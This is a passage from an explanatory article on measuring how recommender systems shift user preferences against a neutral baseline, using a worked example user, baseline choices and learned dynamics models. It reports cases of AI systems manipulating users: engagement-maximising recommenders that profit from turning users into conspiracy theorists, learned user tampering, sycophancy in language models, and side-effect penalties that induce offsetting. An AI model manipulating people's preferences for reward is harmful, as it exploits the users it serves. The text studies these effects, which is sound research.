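# Estimating how user preferences would change without a recommender's influence

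## Why measuring a recommender's influence requires a baseline

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large catalogue to show a person, such as videos, posts or products. Its operators mostly judge it by engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and similar signs of use. But the items it shows can also change what its users like, and engagement metrics don't account for whether that change is good or bad. The system's influence is difficult to measure because preferences also change for many other reasons. Estimating it therefore requires a baseline, which is an account of how the same person's preferences would have developed without the recommender.

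Suppose a user named Marta joins a video site in January and watches almost nothing but cooking videos. Each time she opens the site, she sees a *slate* of ten videos and picks one. The recommender's *policy* is the rule that produces each new slate from her earlier slates and choices. The site's *logs* record every slate and the choice she made from it. By December her logs are full of debate clips and election coverage, and someone at the company wants to know how much of the change the site caused.

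The logs do not record Marta's taste itself. Researchers represent it by a *preference state*, an unobserved quantity that determines how much she values each item at a given time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write this state as a vector $u_t$ and each item as a vector $x$ of the same length, and model the item's value to the user as the product $u_t^\top x$. With only two topics, cooking and politics, Marta might start the year at (0.8, 0.2) and end it at (0.5, 0.6). The value of a recipe video, (1, 0), would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5, while that of a political interview, (0, 1), would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The value of a documentary about food prices, (0.5, 0.5), would change only from 0.5 to 0.55.

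This notion of preference is narrow. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their vector represents the preferences behind momentary choices, not what a person wants in the long run. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes between short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A rise to 0.6 means that Marta now gets more out of political videos, but her political values may not have changed.

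### Total change, natural change and induced shift

Suppose we could read the preference state directly, and Marta's interest in politics rose from 0.2 in January to 0.6 in December, a change of 0.4. Some of that change would have happened on any site, because it was an election year and her sister had taken a job with a campaign. Preferences can shift for many reasons that don't require a recommender. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that they shift with life stage, economic conditions, hunger and scarcity, and the approach of a decision, and that people tend to value an option more after choosing it.

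Now say that under a *neutral policy*, one chosen to stand for the absence of the recommender's influence (random recommendations are a common choice), her interest would have reached 0.5 by December. Then 0.3 of the change would have come about anyway. The remaining 0.1 is the *induced shift*. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the deployed policy and $\pi_0$ for the neutral one,

$$\text{induced shift at time } t \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u_t].$$

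Both terms refer to the same date, so the formula compares December with December, not with January. It uses expectations because neither path is fixed in advance. Slates can involve chance, Marta's choices certainly do, and each choice affects the next slate.

Kanwal and Tran give nearly this formula, but they use a distance between the two expected states instead of subtracting them. That handles vectors with many topics but loses the sign, so a push towards politics and a push away from it look the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that influence must be defined relative to a baseline, and they use the way a person's evaluations would evolve if the system took no action. By their definition, a policy influences the user whenever it changes the probability of any path those evaluations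 might take, even if the average stays the same. For example, if a neutral policy would leave every user at 0.5 and the deployed policy sends half of them to 0.9 and half to 0.1, the average shift across users is zero even though the site has split its audience in two.

An induced shift is not necessarily harmful. Marta may be glad of hers, and the path she would have taken without the site might not have been good for her. Measuring the shift tells us only how much of the change in her preferences depends on the recommender's policy, which we would want to know before arguing about whether the change is good.

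### How a before-and-after comparison goes wrong

Reporting only how much a user's preferences have changed since they arrived, without comparing that change to the neutral path, can overstate or understate the recommender's influence, as a few variations on Marta's year show.

| Politics in January | December, deployed policy | December, neutral policy | Before-to-after change | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
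| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

The shortcut gives the right answer only where Marta's interest would have stayed the same without the site. In the original example, it overstates the site's effect fourfold. Where her interest would have risen to 0.8 without the site, it gets the direction wrong, because the site slowed the rise it appears to have caused. The last row is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because her preferences look stable and the system therefore looks harmless. But a recommender that has learned that Marta likes cooking, and keeps recommending it, may keep her tastes the same when the rest of her life would have changed them.

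Studies of recommender influence have often measured change from users' initial interests, without subtracting the change that would have happened anyway. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) measured how far a simulated user's interests had moved from their starting point, and called the process degenerate if that distance grew without limit. In their model, even a recommender that picks items at random produces degeneration, although slowly. Some of the distance they recorded under more sophisticated recommenders would therefore have accumulated under random recommendations too. They also ran a random recommender, so readers can make the comparison, but the measure itself does not subtract the random recommender's effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguished the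 shift an algorithm causes in its own inputs from shift that would happen without it, as when a crash-prediction model trained on summer data is used on snowy roads. In their simulated news site, however, they also measured users' interests against the initial values.

Viewing logs can also mislead because what people watch depends on the slate as well as on their preferences. Suppose Marta likes cooking and politics equally all year and picks more or less at random from the videos she is shown. If her slates go from two political videos in ten to six in ten, the political share of her viewing rises from 20 to 60 per cent while her preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study based on a field experiment, describes how a temporary intervention can cause such a shift. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category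 seldom shows it, and so collects little evidence that would correct the error. A campaign that briefly promotes the category generates the missing clicks, the recommender updates, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. Anyone comparing viewing before and after would see a lasting change and could easily mistake it for a change in the user's preferences.

### Why nobody observes the neutral path

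Marta spent her one year on the site under the deployed policy, so no record exists of what she would have wanted in December after twelve months of neutral slates. Statisticians call such an unrealised outcome a *counterfactual*. The standard notation for it, the potential-outcomes framework associated with Donald Rubin, assigns each person one outcome per possible treatment, of which we can observe only one. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) applies the framework to recommendations, with a separate potential outcome for each item a user might have received.

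Switching Marta to neutral slates now would not show how her preferences would have changed that year without the recommender's influence. She would start from 0.6, after seeing a lot of election coverage, but the comparison requires her to start from 0.2 the previous January. An analyst also cannot reconstruct the year by editing the logs one slate at a time. If her first February slate had contained no politics, she would have chosen something else, which might have changed both her next slate and her state when she saw it, and any difference would have carried into every later step.

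Data from other users can only partly supply the baseline. If a site had some way to measure preferences, it could randomly assign some newcomers to neutral slates and use the gap between the groups in December to estimate the average induced shift, but not Marta's own. Even the average estimate assumes that a user's outcome depends only on what that user receives, an assumption that *Impatient Bandits* makes explicit and that rules out complicated network effects. If Marta's sister finds political clips through the same recommender and forwards them to her, neutralising only Marta's feed would give a different answer from neutralising everyone's.

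Carroll and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, distinguish two questions that people also tend to confuse: how a user's preferences will develop if a new policy takes over today, and how they would have developed had that policy been in place from the first visit. For Marta, the first question concerns next year and starts from her current preferences, including any changes the site has already caused. Only the second bears on how much of her move to politics the site caused.

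### Systems that optimise only the next click

Recommenders need this scrutiny whether or not they plan ahead. Some learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which software adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. If the reward is engagement, such a system can gain by making users easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, a user who would rather not see conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gains it 100. The system therefore comes out ahead from the third step onwards. A *myopic* system, which optimises only for the next click, would not accept the initial loss, so one proposed remedy has been to keep recommenders myopic.

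Myopia removes that particular incentive but not the recommender's influence. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user whose interest in an item rose by a small fixed step each time they were shown it and clicked, and fell by the same step each time they didn't click. One of their recommenders knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the five highest-ranked items, without modelling how interests change or planning beyond the current slate. The interests still narrowed quickly, because the top items drew clicks, which strengthened the user's interest in them and kept them at the top. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), a Facebook study by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, analyses the same kind of loop, in which preferences drift towards the recommended content while the recommender adapts to the drift.

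A recommender that plans over a short horizon can even influence users in ways that one with a longer horizon would avoid. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, clickbait gets the next click but leaves the user disillusioned with the site. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the later losses and avoids it. The researchers note that avoiding clickbait was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

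A system that looks myopic may not be. Krueger and colleagues trained a simple click predictor on simulated news readers, then added an outer procedure that periodically replaced the weakest of 20 such predictors with copies of the strongest. The predictors had no explicit long-term goal, but the outer procedure favored those that had ended up with more predictable readers, and readers' interests shifted faster and further than without it. An operator therefore can't rely on a policy's stated objective or planning horizon to judge how much it moves people, and has to compare the path of users' preferences under the policy with a baseline path.

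### Where the method came from

Much of the work described so far relies on simulated users whose dynamics a researcher wrote by hand, which is a reasonable way to show that an effect could occur. For example, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) built simulated users whom political posts could polarise, and found that a standard learning algorithm learned to exploit this. They say they did not aim to reproduce polarisation in detail. Hand-written dynamics are a much weaker way to find out how much a real system changes real people, because the answer depends so heavily on the rule the researcher chose. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) illustrates this dependence. When its simulated users received a fixed recommendation and kept clicking at a fixed rate, their final opinions came to resemble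 the recommendation, but when they clicked less and less, they kept the opinions they had started with. The simulation can't show which of these users Marta resembles.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 extended abstract at the RecSys conference, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed learning the dynamics from data instead. The full version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML the following year. They proposed training a model on the logs of past users to predict how preferences respond to slates, then running it under policies those users never encountered. One of these policies shows random slates. They call the way preferences change under it "natural preference shifts" and use this as a reference for judging every other policy before it is deployed.

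The proposal still requires assumptions. The researcher must specify how a preference state and a slate lead to a choice, since the logs contain choices but not preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that this requires far fewer assumptions than specifying all of a user's dynamics, as the earlier simulations had done, and that seems right as far as it goes. They also tested the method on simulated users, because anyone who tries it on real people has no record of their true preferences over time to check the estimate against.

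## Which policy counts as neutral

The formula for the induced shift requires a neutral policy $\pi_0$, and the result can depend heavily on which one the analyst picks, because each candidate defines the recommender's influence differently. If the neutral policy shows Marta nothing, any effect of watching videos counts as the site's influence. If it shows her random videos, only the effect of how the site selects videos counts. The path her preferences would take under the chosen policy is called her *natural preference trajectory*, though some of the candidate policies are less natural than the name suggests.

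### Preferences frozen at their starting value

The simplest reference is the user's initial preferences, and comparing later preferences with them attributes every change to the recommender. This reference isn't a policy, since no way of choosing slates would keep a person's preferences fixed. Carroll and colleagues (2022) call this option very crude. Optimising against it alone would produce a system that actively tries to keep preferences static, which they don't want.

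The same problem arises in research on side effects, which studies how to stop an artificial agent from disrupting its surroundings while it does its job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But if the agent is penalised for departures from the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, it takes the dish off the belt so the customer can't eat it. A recommender penalised for any change in Marta since January would have a similar reason to keep her away from politics in an election year.

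### Random slates and the user who could see everything

Carroll and colleagues base their main reference on how a user's preferences would evolve if the user were "omniscient", with direct access to all content, the ability to process it, and full agency over how their own preferences develop. Such a user would choose from the whole catalogue rather than from a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they approximate this ideal with random slates.

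Their reason is that random slates at least remove the agency of the recommender's policy, which can otherwise change what a user believes is available. If Marta sees debate clips every day, she may come to expect that the site has little else. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, such expectations drive preference change. Simulated users predict future slates from past ones and drift towards preferences that the predicted slates would satisfy.

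Random slates only loosely approximate the ideal, in which a user sees everything and has full control. Marta still sees ten videos at a time, and her clicks don't affect what she sees next, so she has less control than an ordinary recommender would give her. Users' preferences also shift under random slates. In the 2022 simulation, they drifted in the opposite direction from those of users of the two engagement-maximising recommenders.

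Where users drift depends on what the site is drawing from, so "random" is an incomplete description until someone names the pool. Suppose a user's taste for sport starts at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at each step moves a tenth of the way towards sport's share of the feed. If that share is $q$, the taste after $t$ steps is

$$u_t = q + (0.5 - q)\times 0.9^{t}.$$

If the site draws items at random from a catalogue that is 80 per cent sport, the user's taste for sport is about 0.70 after ten steps. If it instead first chooses between sport and everything else with equal odds, then draws an item at random from that group, the taste is still 0.5. Neither policy uses any information about the user. The first reproduces the make-up of the catalogue, which may be mostly sport only because match clips are cheap to produce.

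On real platforms, it is easy to choose the wrong pool of items for a random policy. *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that scoring every item for every user would take too much computation. A faster model or a set of rules therefore selects candidates first, and the main model ranks only those. An engineer who randomises only the ranking will draw from a pool that may already be tailored to the user. Even the full catalogue isn't independent of the recommender, because creators produce more of what it has promoted. A usable definition of a random policy has to specify the pool and the probability of drawing each item from it.

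### A system that does nothing

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume in their 2024 paper an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which at every step takes an action that does nothing. They write $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state at time $t$, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's behaviour, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Over $H$ steps the person follows a path $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, and the *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over such paths when the system never acts:

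$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This definition is clean, but it's hard to say what inaction means for a recommender. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. For a recommender, "off" could mean that Marta sees a blank page, that she gets a search box with no suggestions, or that nobody ever built the site. She might also spend the year watching television, or move to a rival site whose recommender has its own effects on her, and those effects would then be part of the baseline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is difficult to ground in practice, but still find it helpful for theoretical analysis. They argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

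Using inaction as the baseline also measures a different effect from using random slates. Suppose watching any cooking videos at all makes Marta keener on cooking. That effect is part of the induced shift if the baseline is inaction, but it mostly drops out if the baseline is random slates, because she would have come across some cooking videos anyway. A parent deciding whether a child should use the site at all would want the first comparison. The second is closer to what matters to an engineer deciding how to rank the videos, since the site will be showing videos in any case.

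### Starting from the first visit or from the last step

An analyst also has to decide when the neutral policy takes over. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish two baselines. The *inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state it would have reached if the agent had acted as it really did up to the previous step and then done nothing in the last one. The same choice arises for any neutral policy, including random slates.

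In the sport example, the two comparisons give very different results. Suppose the deployed feed is 65 per cent sport, which takes the user's taste from 0.5 to about 0.60 in ten steps, and the neutral policy gives sport and everything else equal odds. Run from the start, the neutral policy leaves the taste at 0.50, so the induced shift is 0.10. Restarted at each step from the user's current state, it gives a difference of only 0.015 per step, however far the user has already moved. Adding the ten differences gives 0.15, which is too high because a neutral feed would have kept moving the user back towards 0.5, undoing part of each earlier shift. The stepwise comparison misses this because it runs the neutral policy for only one step at a time.

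Researchers who train agents still have a good reason to use the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built another environment in which the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline run from the start, so an agent penalised for differing from that baseline collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. A recommender that had helped someone out of a gambling habit could have a similar incentive to lead them back into it, if they would have kept the habit without the recommender. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalises each change only once, when it happens.

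This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase doesn't break immediately, and by the time it does, the breakage is part of the baseline too. Likewise, a slate that gets Marta to subscribe to a political channel may not change her preferences that day but may change them considerably over the following months. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating inaction from two states, one with the last action and one without it, and comparing what follows. This captures the later effects of a single step, but it still starts from a user the system has already influenced, so it can't replace a run that starts from the first visit.

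### Chronological and popularity rankings

In public debate, "no algorithm" usually means a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. This removes the platform's predictions about what each user will click on, but keeps the influence of whatever shaped the list of followed accounts, such as the platform's own suggestions about whom to follow. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) points out that such a feed also rewards accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can contain more borderline material than a more sophisticated ranking. On Facebook, somebody would have to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a feed of every new item would be essentially useless.

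A popularity ranking shows everyone the same most-viewed items. It replaces personalisation with the majority's taste, so the preferences of a user with unusual interests may change more under it than under a personalised feed. It also keeps some of the recommender's past influence, because the most-viewed items include those the recommender promoted.

Legislators have treated both rankings as acceptable alternatives. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021, would have made platforms liable for some of the content their algorithms promote. It exempted chronological order and ranking by views, as well as alphabetical and random order. Lum and Lazovich take such exemptions as a guide to what the bill's drafters might consider neutral. But the exemption depended on whether a reasonable user could understand the order, and an easily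 understood order can still change what people like.

Australia recently faced a choice of this kind. Angus and Nagappa, in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*, describe a campaign for chronological feeds by default, with personalised recommendations only on request. They object that a chronological feed is still an algorithm and comes at the end of a much larger system of search, trending topics, reposting and moderation. The Australian Government's plan, *My feed, My Way*, followed in September 2026. It would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed with personalised recommendations and one drawn from the friends and creators they follow, but it would not impose a chronological default. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November. The Act will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley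 (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) makes clear that the feed choice in Australia's law determines which accounts supply the posts but not how the service orders them. The minister can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. Unless the rules also fix the order, one platform could sort posts from followed accounts by time and another by predicted engagement. An analyst who took "the opt-out feed" as the neutral policy would then be using a different baseline on each. The law aims to give users a choice, so leaving the order open isn't a flaw in it.

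### Whether any ranking is neutral

Lum and Lazovich argue that the usual baselines for measuring *algorithmic amplification* are not neutral. Algorithmic amplification is how much more reach an algorithm gives some content than a neutral baseline would. They simulated 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution, and had the ranking algorithm give some of the accounts an unearned boost. Users had a 5 per cent chance of following each account they were shown. After 50 rounds, the researchers compared the boosted accounts' exposure under the algorithm with their exposure under a chronological feed. When the boost had been the same throughout, they measured no amplification, because the boosted accounts had already gained extra followers and the chronological feed favoured them too. When the earlier rounds had been unbiased, large boosts gave those accounts about four times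 the exposure they got under the chronological feed.

Lum and Lazovich conclude that without a baseline untouched by the system's past behaviour, measuring amplification directly is "difficult if not impossible". They suggest that platforms instead count how many people see plainly harmful content and, for fairness, measure how unequally exposure is spread among groups. These measures of exposure are informative without a baseline, but studying preferences without one would mean going back to comparing users' preferences in January with their preferences in December.

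Stray and colleagues agree that none of the usual baselines is obviously natural or impartial, but they offer a more usable alternative to claiming that a platform amplified something. They suggest saying that an item had a certain percentage more reach in system U than it would have had in system V, which requires describing V but not showing that it is neutral. Their example is a study of political content on Twitter. When Twitter switched its users to an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept 1 per cent of them on the chronological one. The researchers divided the reach of a set of tweets in the algorithmic group by their reach in the chronological group.

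A stated reference is enough for many, but not all, comparisons of preference change. The table compares the feed that is 65 per cent sport, which leaves the user at 0.60 after ten steps, with several references. The shares for the popular items and the followed accounts are invented.

| Reference | Sport in the reference feed | Taste after ten steps | Induced shift of the deployed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
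| Preferences frozen at the start | none shown | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Random, sport and the rest at equal odds | 50% | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Random, whole catalogue | 80% | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Most-viewed items | 90% | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 30% | 0.37 | +0.23 |

The same feed pushes the user towards sport or away from it, depending on the row. "The recommender made this user keener on sport" is therefore a finding only if the speaker names the reference policy.

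Suppose the company considers a second feed, 85 per cent sport, that would leave the user at 0.73. The gap between the two feeds is 0.13 against every reference in the table, because the reference cancels when one shift is subtracted from the other. The company can therefore use any stated reference to find which feed makes users keener on sport, and by how much. But if it wants the feed that changes users' preferences least, the choice of reference matters. The second feed is closer to the whole-catalogue reference (0.03 away, against 0.10 for the first), while the first is closer to the equal-odds reference (0.10 away, against 0.23 for the second). Someone then has to argue for one reference over the other, partly on the basis of whether the change under that reference is good for people.

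### Replacing random slates for a conversational assistant

An analyst who wants to know how a chatbot changes people's preferences needs a reference other than random choice, because a chatbot has no catalogue to draw from. Random words would be useless, and a reply sampled at random from the model is roughly what users already get. There are at least three plausible alternatives.

One candidate for the neutral policy is no assistant at all. Carroll and colleagues use a standard of this kind when discussing acceptable influence, comparing a policy with a status quo in which the system doesn't exist. A student without an AI tutor might use a textbook, ask a friend or give up on the subject, so the analyst still has to work out what would replace the assistant. Under this policy, everything the student gains from the tutor also counts as induced shift. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial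 influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

Another possible baseline is the same model without personalisation, meaning without memory of earlier conversations or a stored profile of the user. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of tailoring across conversations. The baseline would still include tailoring within a conversation, because the model responds to what the person writes, and any tendency it shows towards everyone. Carroll and colleagues cite sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as a documented form of undesirable influence in language models. If an assistant flatters all its users equally, comparing it with its non-personalised version would reveal little or none of the flattery's effect.

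An earlier model is often the most practical choice, since the developer may still have it and records of how people used it. Stray and colleagues list a platform's previous algorithm among the possible baselines for recommenders. For an assistant, the comparison would show what an update changed, but not what the two versions share. If each release nudged users slightly further in the same direction, and the developer compared each one only with its predecessor, each comparison could show a negligible shift while the total grew large. Comparing every release with the same early model would reveal the accumulated change.

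## Learning a user dynamics model from logs

A neutral policy determines which slates Marta would have seen, but not how she would have responded to them. To estimate her response, an analyst needs a *user dynamics model*, which describes how her preference state changes with what she sees and chooses. Researchers have written such models by hand and fitted them to logs, and more recently they have used language models to simulate the user.

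### A hidden state that slates can change

Carroll and colleagues (2022) frame the problem as a *hidden Markov model*, a standard statistical tool. In such a model, a hidden state changes from one step to the next, and the analyst sees only signals whose probabilities depend on that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state but not on the states before it.

The signals are Marta's slate $s_t$ and her choice $x_t$. Her hidden state $z_t$ covers everything about her that affects her future behaviour on the site, including her preference state $u_t$. It needs to include more than preferences because two users who like politics equally today may develop differently if only one of them expects a feed full of it. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the hidden state consists of the user's preferences and their expectations about future slates.

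The *dynamics*, $\mathbb{P}(z_{t+1}\mid z_t, s_t)$, give the probability of each possible next state. In an ordinary hidden Markov model these probabilities are the same at every step, but here they vary with the slate, which is how the recommender influences the user. Because they depend on the whole slate, even a video that Marta scrolls past can affect her.

The *choice model* gives the probability that she picks each item on the slate. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit rule:

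$$\mathbb{P}(x_t = x\mid s_t,u_t)=\frac{e^{\beta x^\top u_t}}{\sum_{x'\in s_t}e^{\beta x'^\top u_t}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow preferences. At $\beta=0$ Marta picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks her favourite item more reliably. Suppose a slate holds one recipe video, (1, 0), and one political interview, (0, 1), and that $\beta=2$. With her January preferences of (0.8, 0.2), she picks the interview with probability $e^{0.4}/(e^{1.6}+e^{0.4})$, or about 0.23. With her December preferences of (0.5, 0.6), the probability is 0.55. If $\beta$ were 4, the January probability would drop to 0.08. Under this rule she always picks something, unless the analyst adds a "none of these" option to every slate.

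An analyst who knew both the dynamics and the choice model could infer Marta's state step by step. Suppose the analyst initially gives a 70 per cent probability to the January preferences and 30 per cent to the December ones, and Marta then picks the interview. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst weights each possibility by how probable it made that choice, which raises the probability of the December preferences from 30 to about 50 per cent. The analyst then uses the dynamics to project these probabilities to the next step, allowing for the effect of the slate, and repeats the process.

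Nobody knows the dynamics of real users. Some algorithms, of which Baum-Welch is the best known, estimate the dynamics and the choice model together. Carroll and colleagues object that Baum-Welch requires linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size, which they don't want to assume about people. Instead, they fix the choice model and learn the rest.

### Training on choices alone

Their network replaces the step-by-step inference with a single learned function. It is a *transformer*, the type of neural network used in today's language models, which processes a sequence by weighing its entries against one another. Its input is $h_t$, the history of slates and choices up to step $t$. It outputs a belief $b_t(u)$, the probability of each possible preference state $u$ at step $t+1$. The network has no explicit hidden state, so it must infer anything else that matters, such as Marta's expectations,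 from the history.

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and the belief is a weighted mixture of four bell-shaped curves wrapped around it. A mixture can have several peaks, so if Marta's history suggests either a lasting or a passing interest in politics, the belief can represent both possibilities instead of averaging them into a moderate interest that fits neither.

The choice model then turns the belief and the next slate into choice probabilities:

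$$\mathbb{P}(x_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},h_t)=\sum_{u} b_t(u)\,\mathbb{P}(x_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},u).$$

This is an average over the preferences she might have, weighted by how likely each is. With the 70–30 belief from before, the probability that she picks the interview is $0.7\times0.23+0.3\times0.55$, or about 0.33.

The logs contain her choice but not her preferences, so training can only score the belief by how well it predicts her choice. The score is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the item she picked. Minimising it over all the logs is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed choices. If Marta picks the interview, the 70–30 belief has a loss of about 1.1. A 30–70 belief would have given the interview a probability of 0.45 and had a loss of only 0.8, so training moves the network towards beliefs like the second one for histories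 like hers. Carroll and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer this way on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each.

The network has to capture preference change to predict well, even though no step in this procedure refers to it explicitly. Suppose users who have seen several political slates in a row then pick politics more often than other users do from the same slate. The network can fit that pattern only by shifting its estimate of their preferences towards politics. The same pattern would appear if the site had sent political slates to people whose interest in politics was already growing. Whether the logs can be used to distinguish this case from one where the slates caused the change depends on how the site chose its slates.

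### Why the model includes preferences at all

An ordinary click predictor trained on the same logs could predict choice probabilities directly from the history and the next slate, without a preference layer or an assumed choice model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this option but reject it because it would lose the underlying structure of preferences.

That structure matters because clicks depend on the slate as well as on preferences, so a good click predictor would forecast different clicks under two policies even if Marta's tastes were the same under both. An analyst could avoid this problem by using the predictor to forecast her response to one fixed test slate after each history. This is a reasonable measure of behaviour and requires fewer assumptions, but it only covers the items on the test slate. A preference vector assigns a value to every item, so the analyst can also use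 it to estimate how much Marta would have valued the videos she chose on the real site if she had developed under the neutral policy. Penalties for induced shifts rely on this estimate.

Any error in the choice model carries over into the estimated preferences. If the site starts playing the first video on the page automatically and putting politics first, a logit rule with no term for position will count those plays as evidence of a growing taste for politics. Different beliefs about preferences can also imply the same choice probabilities, so predicting choices well doesn't show that the estimated preferences are right.

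### Dynamics written by hand

The main alternative is to specify the rules by which preferences change, leaving little or nothing to learn from logs. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that such rules should start from effects that psychologists have documented. They write equations for three of these effects, in which the system recommends a single item $x_t$ at each step and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how fast preferences change.

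*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often:

$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\gamma\,(x_t-u_t).$$

The earlier sport example, in which taste moved a tenth of the way towards the feed at each step, followed this rule with $\gamma=0.1$. With the same $\gamma$, one political video would move Marta's taste from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.72, 0.28).

*Operant conditioning* makes the response depend on whether the item was better or worse than expected. The surprise $\sigma_t$ compares the user's rating of the item with a weighted average of past ratings, and is positive when the item beats that average:

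$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\gamma\,|\sigma_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(\sigma_t)\,x_t-u_t\big).$$

If the political video disappointed Marta, with a surprise of −0.5, her interest in politics would fall from 0.2 to 0.14.

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency to return to a personal baseline $\bar u$ after any change:

$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\gamma\,(\bar u-u_t).$$

The recommended item doesn't appear in this last equation, so if hedonic adaptation were the only process changing preferences, they would follow the same path under every policy and the induced shift would always be zero. Under mere exposure, any lasting difference between two feeds produces a nonzero shift.

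The psychological evidence doesn't settle which rule to use. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each additional exposure to images of fictitious products raised the rated attractiveness of the products' proportions by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also cite a study in which listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks. Both effects are probably real, but they were measured in settings very different from a year of using a video site. Curmei and colleagues did not test their equations against data from a deployed recommender, and their operant-conditioning rule makes preferences swing back and forth in a way they had not seen reported in psychology.

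They also criticise Carroll and colleagues for basing simulated users on an economic theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether the theory suits recommender systems. This is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't affect the network, which learns from slates and choices without access to the simulated users' rules.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule from research on political opinion called *biased assimilation*. People move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike:

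$$\tilde u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta_t\,(u_t^\top x_t)\,x_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=\frac{\tilde u_{t+1}}{\lVert\tilde u_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

The product $u_t^\top x_t$ is the user's affinity for the item, the step size $\eta_t$ sets how strongly the user reacts, and the division keeps the preference vector at length 1. Showing the same item repeatedly turns small initial differences in affinity into large ones. With $\eta_t$ fixed at 0.1, Dean and Morgenstern's derivation implies that a user whose affinity starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.7 after 24 steps and approaches 1, the maximum. A user who starts at −0.1 moves towards −1 at the same speed.

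The choice between these rules also determines the natural trajectory. In Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure simulation, random recommendations pulled preferences towards the centre of the item space, where the user is close to indifferent. By contrast, Dean and Morgenstern describe earlier work in which biased assimilation almost surely polarised a population in the long run, even though everyone saw the same randomly chosen content.

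### Letting data choose among simple rules

A *linear state-space model* lets the data decide some of this while keeping the equations simple:

$$u_{t+1}=A\,u_t+B\,x_t+c+\varepsilon_t.$$

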